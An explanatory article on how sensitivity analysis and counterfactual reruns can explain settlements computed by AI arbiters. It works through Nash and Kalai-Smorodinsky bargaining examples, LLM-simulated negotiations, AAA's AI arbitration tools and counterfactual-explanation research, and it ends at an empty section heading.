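# Sensitivity analysis and counterfactual reruns as explanations of AI-computed settlements

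## What is being explained, and what a rerun is

An AI-computed settlement is a set of terms that an AI system, acting as an arbiter, works out to end a dispute or to divide something that two parties both want. The terms may be a single sum of money or a package, such as a price, a delivery date and a share of the legal costs. The arbiter works from each party's stated inputs, which are its priorities, its version of the facts, its arguments, and its walk-away value (what it would get without a settlement). The arbiter usually cannot check whether these inputs are true.

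A party who receives such a settlement will want to know why it got that figure and not a better one. One way to answer is to change something a party stated, compute the settlement again, and compare the two results. This second computation is a rerun. Engineers and economists have long relied on reruns to examine their models, under the name of sensitivity analysis. Machine-learning researchers rely on them for a related method, the counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what would have had to be different for the result to change.

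### The case of A and B

Two companies, A and B, ran a project together and have 100 thousand dollars left in a joint account. Neither can draw on it without the other's signature. Either could sue, but legal fees and delay would use up most of the money. A expects to get 20 thousand from a lawsuit, and B, which has less paperwork, expects 10 thousand. They give these figures to an arbiter, along with their accounts of who did what, and the arbiter awards 55 thousand to A and 45 thousand to B. This award splits the surplus equally, where the surplus is what the two companies gain by agreeing instead of going to court.

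A had hoped for 60, and B thinks half would have been fair. Both ask for an explanation, and what counts as one depends on how the arbiter works.

### Two forms of arbiter

The simpler form applies a bargaining formula to a few numbers from the stated inputs, chiefly the walk-away values and how much each party cares about each issue. It solves for the terms that satisfy a rule its designers chose in advance. The usual rule is the Nash bargaining solution, published by John Nash in 1950, which picks the available agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their walk-away values. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), an economic theory paper, calls this a common assumption in applied economics about how bargaining ends, and counts out-of-court settlement among the settings where bargaining is pervasive.

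A formula makes a settlement easy to explain if the system really solves it, because anyone who has the inputs can then redo the calculation. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes a neural network that only approximates the Nash formula. The network takes in each party's walk-away value, budget and priorities, then refines random noise step by step into a division, with a penalty that pushes the last steps toward the Nash solution. It is meant for cases where nobody can write down the full range of possible agreements, which an exact solver needs. On artificial problems with a known answer, the network reached 99.45% on "Nash efficiency", the paper's measure of how near the output comes to the best attainable. On two collections of real human negotiations, it reached 88.67% and 54.24%. Telling a party from the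 second collection that the Nash formula produced its share would be a poor account of what the system did, even though the system was designed to approximate that formula.

The other form of arbiter simulates the negotiation the parties might have had. It writes a brief from each party's stated inputs and gives each brief to a separate language model. The two models trade offers and arguments in ordinary sentences until they agree or reach an impasse, and any agreement becomes the settlement. The procedure doesn't have to compute a surplus. The negotiation might end at 55 for A, but it might also end at 50 because both models drifted to the middle, or at 62 because the model playing A opened high.

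Singh and colleagues point out that human negotiators anchor on first offers and often accept an early deal rather than seek a better one, and that a model trained to imitate their dialogues picks up the same habits. On one of the datasets of human negotiations, widely used generative models scored close to zero on efficiency. This result may not carry over to a general-purpose language model playing a party, which has learned from much wider text than negotiation records, but it is still a reason to check what a simulated bargain depends on before trusting it.

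### Why the written reasons may not be enough

A party who asks "why 55?" wants to know which inputs made a difference to the result. A simulated negotiation leaves a transcript, and a language model can write a page of reasons for any result. These texts may be accurate, but they show only which inputs came up.

Suppose A told the arbiter that its walk-away value was 20 and that its staff had put in twice as many hours as B's. The arbiter applies the formula, gets 55 for A, and has a language model write up the result. According to the write-up, A receives the larger share because of its greater contribution and its stronger position outside the deal. The first reason is wrong. The formula does not use hours, so A would have received 55 without mentioning them, but a reader who has only the write-up cannot find this out.

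Transcripts have the same weakness. The model playing B may concede that A worked longer hours and then settle on the number it would have accepted anyway. An input can also move the result without anyone mentioning it. Suppose A's brief happens to contain the figure 70, from an old invoice, and the model playing A opens at 70 because of it. That opening may raise the offers that follow, while the transcript shows only reasonable-sounding concessions.

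A rerun avoids this problem by testing the arbiter instead of reading its explanation. We delete the sentence about hours from A's inputs, leave everything else unchanged, and compute again. If A still gets 55, the hours had no effect (for the formula arbiter, this is conclusive). If A gets well below 55, the hours counted, even if the explanation never mentioned them. The rerun doesn't show whether hours should count, which is a decision for the people who choose the arbiter.

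### Repeats and reruns

A rerun changes one or more stated inputs, whereas a repeat runs the same model on the same inputs with the same settings, only to see how much the settlement varies when nothing is changed.

An exact formula for dividing a sum of money gives A 55 every time. In a simulated negotiation, each model normally picks its words partly at random and an early word affects the reply, so two runs on identical briefs can end on different figures. If five repeats give A 55, 52, 58, 54 and 56, and a rerun without the sentence about hours gives 53, the rerun doesn't show that the sentence mattered, because the arbiter also gives figures around 53 with the sentence left in. A rerun that gave 35 would suggest that it did matter, because 35 is far outside the range of the repeats. A single rerun of a random arbiter explains very little without repeats, because they are needed to distinguish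 these two cases.

Formulas can also give random results in special cases. *Rational Bargaining* considers an item that two people both want and that nobody can divide. The Nash solution prescribes a coin toss here, so an arbiter that followed it exactly would award the item to each person in about half the repeats. The paper treats this as an objection to the Nash solution, because it holds that a rational decision maker would toss a coin only between outcomes that it regarded as equally good. The explanation of such a result is that the winner won by luck, and a rerun with a different outcome may differ only because the coin was tossed again.

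The changed input also has to be the only difference between the runs. If A's walk-away value appears on a form and again in a covering letter, whoever runs the test must change both, or the arbiter will receive two conflicting values. If the provider has updated the model since the original run, the comparison mixes the effect of the input with the effect of the update. So the operator has to keep the original inputs, the instructions to the model, the model version and the settings. Without them, it can still produce a new settlement, but the difference from the old one will be hard to interpret.

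### How far it moves, and what would have changed it

Sensitivity analysis starts with a change to an input and measures how far the result moves. More generally, the term refers to the study of how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its inputs. The basic form treats the model as a black box, so the analyst can run it without seeing inside. In the case of A and B, raising A's walk-away value from 20 to 30 raises A's share from 55 to 60. This finding describes the size of an effect, so it has to include the starting point and the change in the input. Without them, a claim such as "The settlement is sensitive to A's walk-away value" is too vague to check.

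A counterfactual explanation starts instead from a result that the party would have preferred. B wanted half, and would have received 50 had its walk-away value been 20 instead of 10. This is a single sentence about B's own case, and B can follow it without having seen the formula. However, it does not tell B what a value of 15 would have brought, and it is not the only true counterfactual, since B would also have received 50 if *A's* walk-away value had been 10. Someone has to choose which of these to tell B, and the choice affects whether B concludes that its own alternative was too weak or that A's was too strong.

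Both kinds of statement are about the arbiter. They hold whether or not B's lawsuit was actually worth 10, and they are not evidence of what the two companies would have agreed on by negotiating directly.

### The nearest systems in use

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept a neutral arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit arbitration provider, runs two AI systems that resemble the arbiter in this case but differ from it in an important way.

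The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator opened in November 2025. At first it took only two-party, documents-only construction disputes, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. It now also takes commercial cases under the same limits, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Both sides must opt in. They upload position statements, evidence and legal authority. The AI summarises the submissions and then the whole case, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The parties never see this analysis or the draft.

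Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and the human arbitrator may then approve, edit or rewrite any of it. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The association stresses that a human always decides the case, but the wording of the rules gives the software a bigger part than that suggests. The extent of the human role will depend on how much arbitrators rewrite in the time they have.

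The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported that the system had issued no awards in its first months, as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported that claims were capped at $25,000, which would have excluded A and B. It also noted that no court had yet ruled on whether an award from an AI-assisted process is enforceable.

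The other system, the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, is for one party alone. A legal team uploads the materials for both sides, checks the AI's summaries and list of issues, and gets an analysis with citations to the record and a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part, and the decision is not binding. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the tool in March for construction disputes, with the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. For the August launch, it planned to widen the scope to documents-only commercial and construction cases, excluding international disputes and those between payers and providers. The association describes the simulator as neutral by design, but that can only apply to how it weighs the file, since the user chooses what to upload as the opponent's case.

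A Canadian provider, ADR Chambers (2026), launched a comparable service in August for disputes over small sums. Its AI makes findings and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator checks the reasoning before the award goes out.

All three systems model a decision on the merits, not a bargain. An arbitrator who decides on the merits asks what the contract and the law give each party. If the contract between A and B assigned two thirds of any leftover money to A, A would get about 67, even if a lawsuit would leave A with only 20 after costs. A bargaining formula would start from the 20, and the contract would affect the result only by changing what each company could expect without a deal. A simulated award can still be used in such a formula when the parties' alternative to settling is arbitration, because the award minus the cost of obtaining a real one is a fair estimate of a walk-away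 value. The American Arbitration Association suggests that the simulator may inform settlement or mediation.

Reruns also make sense for a merits decision, but the things to change are exhibits, legal arguments and disputed dates. A user of the simulator could in principle upload an altered file and compare the two decisions, and the American Arbitration Association lists testing strategies among the tool's uses. The simulator's own explanation is a written, issue-by-issue account of how and why it reached its conclusions. This account doesn't show whether an issue that takes up two pages had any effect on the outcome.

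With the AI Arbitrator, the parties have no draft to compare a rerun against. The software is updated over time and had reached release 1.6 about a year after launch, so the association could do a rerun internally only if it had kept the release that handled the case. Even then, the rerun would explain only the draft. If the human arbitrator had changed the draft, the arbitrator would have to explain the award.

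## How a settlement shifts when it comes from a bargaining formula

An exact formula normally gives the same settlement for the same inputs, so no run needs repeating. Anyone who knows the formula can also skip most of the reruns with changed inputs, because a little algebra gives the settlement for every value of an input. It also gives the slope, which is how far the settlement moves when the input rises by one unit.

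### Dividing a sum of money

The Nash rule comes from four conditions on a reasonable bargain. No other agreement should be better for both parties. Two parties in identical positions should get the same. Removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the agreement, and neither should changing the units in which a party's satisfaction is expressed. Nash (1950) proved in *The Bargaining Problem* that maximizing the product of the parties' gains is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

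For A and B, write dA and dB for the two walk-away values and x for A's share of the 100. A gains x − dA and B gains 100 − x − dB. A common extension gives A a bargaining weight p, between 0 and 1, and gives B the rest. The rule then chooses the x that maximizes

(x − dA)^p × (100 − x − dB)^(1 − p)

Kıbrıs (2008) explains in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that these weighted rules keep all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment. With p = 1/2, they reduce to the ordinary Nash rule.

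Moving a little money from B to A raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best x the two effects, measured as proportions, cancel out:

p / (x − dA) = (1 − p) / (100 − x − dB)

Solving for x gives A's share:

x = dA + p(100 − dA − dB)

So A gets its walk-away value plus a fraction p of the surplus. With dA = 20, dB = 10 and p = 1/2, A gets 20 plus half of the surplus of 70, or 55. Each company gains 35, which agrees with Nash's remark that the parties make the same money profit when they can pay each other and each values money in proportion to the amount.

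The slopes follow directly from the formula:

| Input | Change in A's share per unit | With p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's walk-away value | 1 − p | up 0.5 |
| B's walk-away value | −p | down 0.5 |
| Sum to divide | p | up 0.5 |
| A's bargaining weight | 100 − dA − dB | up 7 for each extra 0.1 |

A's own slope is less than 1 because an extra thousand in A's walk-away value adds a thousand to what A gets back first but removes a thousand from the surplus, of which A would have had a fraction p. Raising dA from 20 to 30 therefore raises the amount A receives from 55 to 60. If B's walk-away value also rises by 10, A receives 55 again.

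A's own walk-away value matters less when A has a larger bargaining weight. At p = 0.8, A receives 76. Raising dA by 10 increases that amount by only 2, while raising dB by 10 reduces it by 8. If a rerun shows that A's alternative hardly affects the result, the reason may be that A already takes most of the surplus.

The direction of these effects holds well beyond the division of money. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions with Respect to the Disagreement Point*, found that the best-known rules all give a party more when its walk-away value rises and everything else stays the same. With three or more parties, others may gain too. But *On the Sensitivity Matrix of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, by Engwerda and Douven, showed that under the Nash rule at least one party loses when another's walk-away value rises, which in a two-party settlement must be the other party.

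Inputs that don't appear in the formula have a slope of zero everywhere. Kıbrıs notes that all the rules in the survey treat two disputes as identical if they offer the same payoffs and walk-away values, whatever else differs between them, and that critics have objected to this. A's claim about its staff's hours can therefore affect the result only if somebody turns it into a number in the formula, for example by giving A a weight of 0.6 (which would pay A 62).

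The slope also affects what the companies do before they approach an arbiter. Suppose A spends 1 thousand on collecting evidence, and this makes its lawsuit worth 4 thousand more. A's settlement rises by 2 thousand, a net gain of 1 thousand. If B does the same, the settlement returns to 55 and 45, and each company has lost 1 thousand. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarcı, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this kind of waste in a model where parties can invest in "guns", which improve their threats but shrink what they have to divide. When the parties were evenly matched, the best rule for both was the one that gave threats the least influence. The formula treats a better lawsuit and an exaggerated one the same way, so the same slope also rewards a party for overstating its walk-away value.

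### The point where there is no deal

The formula does not apply when dA + dB is above 100, because no division then gives each company as much as it says it can get alone. Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain.

Suppose B's value stays at 10 while A's stated value rises. At 80, A receives 85. At 89, A receives 89.5 and B receives 10.5. At 91, there is no settlement. The slope doesn't indicate that the settlement is about to disappear, since it is one half at 20 and still one half at 89.

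How much A loses from the jump depends on whether its figure is true. If A's lawsuit really is worth 91, A goes to court and gets about what the last possible settlement would have paid. If the lawsuit is worth 20, A drops from almost 90 to 20. B loses little in either case, because its gain from the deal had already shrunk to almost nothing.

A program that only evaluates the formula will miss the threshold. Given dA = 95 and dB = 10, it will award 92.5 to A and 7.5 to B, so each company gets less than it said it could get alone. The arbiter must first compare dA + dB with the sum to be divided, and report an impasse if dA + dB is larger.

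### The same change under another rule

Now suppose the project's grant bars A from receiving more than 60 of the leftover money. The Nash rule still gives A 55. That division was the best before and is still allowed, so Nash's condition about removed options requires the rule to choose it again.

Some people find this unreasonable. B might argue that A should settle for less because the most A can hope for is now much less than the 90 it once was. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes this into account. It calculates the most each party could get if the other received only its walk-away value, and gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

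With the cap, A could rise from 20 to at most 60, a gain of 40. B could rise from 10 to 80, a gain of 70. The rule divides the surplus of 70 in the ratio 40 to 70:

A's share = 20 + 70 × 40 / (40 + 70) ≈ 45.5

Each company ends up with about 64% of its largest possible gain. The two rules respond differently to almost any rerun from here:

| Inputs | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
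|---|---|---|
| Cap of 60, other inputs as before | 55 | 45.5 |
| Cap raised to 70 | 55 | 49.2 |
| Cap removed | 55 | 55 |
| Cap of 60, A's walk-away value raised to 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Cap of 60, B's walk-away value raised to 20 | 50 | 44 |

In the most striking row, raising B's walk-away value by 10 reduces what A receives by 5 under Nash but only 1.5 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The surplus shrinks by 10 under both formulas, but under Kalai-Smorodinsky A also gets a larger share of it, because B's largest possible gain falls from 70 to 60.

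Without a cap, each party's largest possible gain is the whole surplus, so the two rules always divide a sum of money the same way if the parties have equal weights and value money in proportion to the amount. No rerun that changed only the walk-away values could therefore show which rule the arbiter was using, but a single rerun with a cap of 60 would. The cap can also matter under Nash. If it fell to 50, A would get 50, and each further reduction in the cap would reduce A's share by the same amount.

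In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) found that if each party's payoff runs from 0 (no deal) to 1 (the best it could get), the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results are never more than about 0.37 apart in straight-line distance. For the capped division between A and B, they are about 0.27 apart. The gap is largest when the second party can have its full payoff of 1 until the first has 0.5, and after that loses two units for every unit the first party gains. Under Nash, the first party gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, both get two thirds. Steinerberger concludes that Nash perhaps overemphasizes the second party's advantage while Kalai-Smorodinsky ignores it, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

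A variation on this case shows that extra options can hurt a party under the Nash rule. It starts with a smaller set of agreements whose outer corner gives each party two thirds, and both rules choose that point. It then adds an agreement worth 0.5 to the first party and 1 to the second, while keeping every earlier option. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still chooses the original point, but the Nash rule chooses the new agreement, and the first party falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is designed to prevent this. As Kıbrıs explains, new options can't make a party worse off under that rule as long as the most the other party could get stays the same.

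Under some rules, changing a party's walk-away value doesn't change the settlement. Kıbrıs points out that this is true of the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of the parties' utilities. This rule may even leave a party worse off than walking away, unless the designer adds a restriction to prevent it.

Caps also matter when an input is uncertain. Suppose the Nash rule has a cap of 60, and A's lawsuit is worth 30 on the best estimate but could as easily be worth 20 or 40. A receives 60 if the lawsuit is worth 30 and 55 if it is worth 20, but if it is worth 40, the cap keeps A's share at 60. The low and high cases average 57.5 rather than 60, so the errors don't cancel out as they would without the cap. According to *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is stable under small random changes to the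 walk-away values, which can give one party an incentive to disturb those values.

### What caution costs

The calculations so far assume that each thousand is worth the same to a company as the one before. A company close to bankruptcy might care far more about its first 20 thousand than its last 20, and would turn down gambles that a richer company would accept. Economists call this risk aversion and represent it with a curved utility function. A simple choice for company A is x^g, where x is the sum it receives. A is neutral about risk when g = 1, but when g = 0.5 it values a coin toss between 100 and nothing the same as a guaranteed 25.

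Let both walk-away values be zero and let B be neutral about risk. The Nash rule with equal weights maximizes x^g × (100 − x), which gives

x = 100g / (1 + g)

A receives 50 at g = 1 and 33.3 at g = 0.5. The cautious party gets less because, at an equal split with g = 0.5, moving 1 thousand from A to B lowers A's utility by about 1% and raises B's by 2%, so the product goes up. The product is largest when the two percentages match, which happens when A has 33.3 and each side's change is 1.5%.

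Kıbrıs applies the same numbers to a tariff negotiation and finds that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the cautious party slightly more, 38 out of 100. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved more generally in 1981 that under both rules a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent.

The penalty depends heavily on the other inputs. With the original walk-away values of 20 and 10, changing g from 1 to 0.5 lowers A's share only from 55 to about 51.4. The drop is small because A is sure of getting at least 20, and the utility curve is much straighter above 20 than near zero.

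To set g, an arbiter might ask each company what certain sum it would accept in place of a coin toss for 100 thousand. If A answers 40 thousand instead of 50 thousand, the matching g is about 0.76, and with zero walk-away values A's share falls from 50 thousand to 43 thousand. A manager could easily give that answer without realizing that it costs A 7 thousand, but a rerun with a different answer would show the difference. In this simple case, a g of 0.5 gives exactly the same share as a bargaining weight of one third, so the settlement alone doesn't reveal whether A's smaller share comes from g or from the weight.

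The 1981 result assumes that the parties know what an agreement will bring them. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements whose outcomes are uncertain and might leave a party worse off than no deal. If A were paid in shares of a new venture that could fail, a more cautious A might need better terms before signing, so caution could raise its settlement.

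The result also depends on which gambles a party is cautious about. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that under the Nash rule the relevant caution is about gambles with bad outcomes, such as a breakdown of the talks. They prove that a party can be more cautious than another about all gambles except those with some chance of breakdown or a comparably bad result, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. A form with a single coin-toss question, used to fit a single g, can't represent such a party, because with this family of curves a company that is more cautious about one gamble is more cautious about all of them.

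### Two issues, and inputs that seem not to matter

A settlement with several parts can respond much less smoothly than a sum of money. Suppose A and B also have to share time on a test rig and time on a computing cluster. They can't sell either one, and neither company can use them without an agreement, so both walk-away values are zero. Each company spreads 100 points over the two issues to show its priorities, and half of an issue is worth half of its points. B puts 40 points on the rig and 60 on the cluster. The Nash rule, with equal weights, gives these results as A changes its own points:

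| A's points for the rig | A's share of the rig | A's share of the cluster | Worth to A, in A's points | Worth to B, in B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 50 | 60 |
| 45 | 100% | 9% | 50 | 54.5 |
| 41 | 100% | 15% | 50 | 50.8 |
| 39 | 0% | 83% | 50.8 | 50 |
| 30 | 0% | 83% | 58.3 | 50 |

As long as A puts more than 40 points on the rig, it values the rig more, relative to the cluster, than B does. An efficient split therefore gives A all of the rig before any of the cluster. If A puts 50 points or more on the rig, it gets only the rig. Giving it 1% of the cluster as well would raise A's total by at most 1% and lower B's by 1%, so the product of their totals wouldn't increase. If A puts between 40 and 50 points on the rig, the rule also gives it just enough cluster time to bring its total to 50 points.

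Below 40, A now cares relatively more about the cluster than B does, so A gets cluster time first. Its share never takes up the whole cluster, so it gets no rig time. At exactly 40, the two companies have the same priorities, and every package worth 50 points to each gives the same product. The formula ranks these packages equally, so the result depends on which one the software finds first.

Going from 41 to 39 therefore takes the whole rig away from A and gives A most of the cluster, but the value of A's package, by its own points, rises only from 50 to 50.8. If 39 was a typing error for 41, A loses less than one point by it. The change would look drastic in a rerun report that listed only the terms, and trivial if the report listed only the utilities. A's engineers would probably want to know about both, since they have to move their work from one machine to the other.

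Nash thought that the value of a bargain to each party should depend continuously on the numbers that describe it. This holds here, since small changes in the stated values always produce small changes in the utilities, but the terms can still jump. *Continuity Properties of Equilibrium Prices and Allocations in Linear Fisher Markets* (Megiddo and Vazirani, 2007) proves the general version for a market in which buyers with fixed budgets divide several goods. When the budgets are equal, the market's outcome is the division that maximizes the product of the buyers' utilities, which is the same calculation as for A and B. In the paper's example, one buyer values two goods equally, while the other values the first good at 1 and the second at some lower number. The division stays the same as long as that number is below 1, but becomes undetermined when it reaches 1.

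These flat stretches are easy to misread, because a slope of zero shows only that small changes to the input have no effect. Suppose A put 70 points on the rig, and the operator reruns the formula with 60 and 80. The settlement stays the same, so the operator tells A that its priorities didn't affect it. But A has the rig because of those priorities, and with 30 points it would have had none of it.

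Nash's barter example has the same feature. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them, and each object has a stated value to each of them. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. The pen is worth 10 to Bill, more than any other object is worth to either of them, but that value could be anything from 8 to 13 without changing the trade. Above 13, the rule uses a lottery that sometimes leaves the knife with Jack. If the pen were worth nothing to Bill, it would stay with Jack and the rest of the trade would change too.

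The hours that A's staff worked also have a slope of zero, but for a different reason, since no figure for the hours would change the result. A single rerun with a small change can't distinguish the two cases. With a formula, the operator can compute the settlement over the whole range of an input and report where it starts to change. For A's points, this happens at 50 and again at 40. A search for the smallest decisive change would check those values first.

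## Finding the smallest change that would have altered the settlement

A hoped for 60 and received 55. To tell A what would have produced 60, someone has to change the inputs until the settlement gives A that amount. Many changes would do this, but most are useless as explanations. For example, A would have received 60 if its lawsuit had been worth 55 and B's had been worth 35. The usual approach is therefore to look for the smallest change that works.

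### The search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this into a search that a computer can run. They were writing about automated decisions such as loan refusals, and wanted explanations that nobody would need to understand the inside of a model to use. Their search looks for the changed input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

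λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the result for the changed input, y′ is the result the person wanted, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first part penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. λ sets how heavily a miss is penalized. The programmer solves the problem with a low λ, then raises λ and solves again until the result is close enough to the target.

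Suppose only A's walk-away value can change, and distance is the size of that change in thousands. With λ at 0.2 or below, the best answer is no change, because the penalty for missing the target is too small to justify one. With λ at 1, the answer is a walk-away value of 28, which gives A 59. With λ at 10, it is 29.8, which gives A 59.9. The answer approaches 30 as λ rises, so a programmer who stops raising λ early will report a value slightly below 30.

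For the formula arbiter, algebra gives the smallest change. A receives 50 plus half the gap between the two walk-away values. The gap is now 10, and A needs it to be 20. A's value could rise from 20 to 30, or B's could fall from 10 to 0. These changes are the same size, but only the first is to A's own value.

When the arbiter is a language model, the operator can skip the search and ask the model what would have changed its result, but the answer may be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on three small prediction tasks, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million. The tasks had so few inputs that the researchers could run a model on every combination and see exactly where its answer flipped. When they asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but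 was far larger than necessary. To get a price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the inputs allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most proposals were too small to work. The models found the exact smallest change 2.9% of the time without that instruction and 14.9% with it. Newer models may do better, but the operator should still check any such answer with a rerun.

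### Necessary and sufficient reasons

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) asked what kinds of answer a counterfactual explanation can give. They defined nine axioms, or properties one might want from a method, and proved which of them can hold together. The axioms separate five types of counterfactual, which belong to two families, necessary reasons and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is a part of the actual input for which any replacement would change the result. A sufficient reason is a new value that would change the result.

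One example is an invented program that chooses an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach on every hot day, the mountains for a climber in mild weather or a skier in freezing weather, and the cinema in all other cases. On a hot day, the heat is a necessary reason for the beach, because the program would not choose the beach in mild or freezing weather. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program chooses the cinema, and that choice has no necessary reason. Changing only the weather would alter the choice if the day became hot but not if it became mild, and changing only the favourite activity would alter it if the friend liked skiing but not if the friend liked climbing.

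More generally, one of the impossibility theorems shows that no method can always give an answer, build that answer only from parts of the actual input, and guarantee that every replacement changes the result.

Applying this to A means sorting the settlements into those that give A at least 60 and those that don't. A's result then has no necessary reason, since replacing the 20 with 21 would still leave A below 60. This will be common when the inputs are sums of money. A walk-away value of 30 is a sufficient reason, but only because B's value is 10. If B had stated 12, A would have received 59 with a value of 30. Amgoud and Cooper call such a reason credulous. A sceptical sufficient reason works whatever the other inputs are, and here it is a walk-away value of 60. The formula never gives A less than its walk-away value, so A would get at least 60 or there would be no deal. A therefore "needed"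 30 if it can count on B's figure staying at 10, and 60 if it can't.

The other three types are local necessary reasons, global necessary reasons and global sufficient reasons. A global reason explains a whole class of results rather than one party's case. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including the one from 2017, produce credulous sufficient reasons. They think necessary reasons suit people better because one short statement covers every possible replacement. For a settlement, this would mostly help with yes-or-no inputs, such as whether B signed off the work.

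One rerun can confirm that a change alters the settlement, but proving that no smaller change would do so is computationally hard in general, even when the whole model is open to inspection.

### What may change, and how to measure it

A would also have received 60 if the joint account had held 110 instead of 100. This change is as small as the other two, but knowing about it is of no use to either company. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) has the searcher first define a "mutable parameter space", which lists the inputs that may change and the limits on each. The right list depends on what A wants to do. A would list only its own inputs if it were preparing for its next dispute, but would include B's if it suspected that B had exaggerated.

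B can always decide not to sue, so its walk-away value can't go below zero. If A had wanted 62, no change to that value alone would have been enough.

The next choice is the distance. Even with two inputs, both in thousands, it affects the answer:

| Change that gives A 60 | Inputs changed | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's value from 20 to 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B's value from 10 to 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
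| A's value to 25 and B's to 5 | 2 | 10 | 7.1 |

Straight-line distance favours spreading a change over several inputs, which makes the explanation clumsy. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each input's change by its typical variation across other cases, measured as the median distance from the median, and adding up the results. This usually leaves most inputs unchanged, but it can break ties in odd ways. Suppose that either raising the walk-away value of A, the first party, by 10 or lowering that of B, the second party, by 10 would alter the settlement. If the typical variation in the arbiter's earlier cases was 20 for the first party's value and 5 for the second party's, the change to A's value counts as 0.5 and the change to B's counts as 2. A would then hear only about its own value, for reasons unrelated to its dispute.

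Without such an adjustment, the answers can be absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance test score and their race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, a test score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search found that the student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Grade averages span only a few points, so a jump that was huge for a grade average counted as a small distance. With the adjusted distance, the search left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the test score to 34.9.

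Settlements depend on priorities and facts as well as money, and there is no natural common scale for comparing changes in them. If A moves 10 priority points from the test rig to the cluster, two numbers change by 10 each, although A has changed its mind about only one thing. Gower's distance, which Mayne and colleagues used, divides a numerical change by the input's full range and counts a changed category as 1. Raising A's walk-away value by 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 therefore counts as 0.1, while changing "B approved the work" from yes to no counts as 1. A search with this distance will tend to report changes in money even when the approval decided the outcome of a simulated negotiation.

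The search so far also assumes that one input can change while the rest stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification as sensible, partly because people can use the results to look for errors in their data, and partly because it is hard to build an accurate model of how inputs cause one another. Huang and Grote (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that Karimi and colleagues have argued for searching over actions instead and counting all the effects of each one.

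If A found a signed delivery note, its lawsuit would become more valuable and B's case would become weaker. Suppose B's walk-away value falls by 0.5 for each 1 that A's rises. A then gets 60 with a walk-away value of only 26.7, because B's has dropped to 6.7. But if A's value rises because the court has cut its fees, B's may rise by just as much, and A will still get 55 however far the fees fall. "A needed a walk-away value of 30" is therefore correct for the formula but misleading about both situations. This is also a practical problem in a simulated negotiation, where a brief that claims a better lawsuit without new evidence may persuade nobody.

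### Changing a fact or changing what was said

"If A's walk-away value had been 30" can describe three situations. A's lawsuit might have been worth 30, and A would have reported 30. The lawsuit might have been worth 20, and A would have misstated it as 30. Or the lawsuit might have been worth 30 all along, and A entered 20 by mistake.

The arbiter has only the stated figure, so all three situations lead to the same rerun and the same 60, but they call for different responses. In the first, A might invest in better records before its next project. In the second, A has learned from the explanation how large a lie it would have needed to change the settlement. In the third, A has grounds to ask for a correction.

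Wachter and colleagues note that their counterfactuals describe what a system's conclusion depends on, which need not match reality. The accurate wording for A is "if you had *told the arbiter* 30, you would have received 60". A statement about the lawsuit itself also assumes that A would have reported its value correctly. Likewise, "if B's lawsuit had been worthless" assumes that B would have admitted it.

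### When several settlements are equally good

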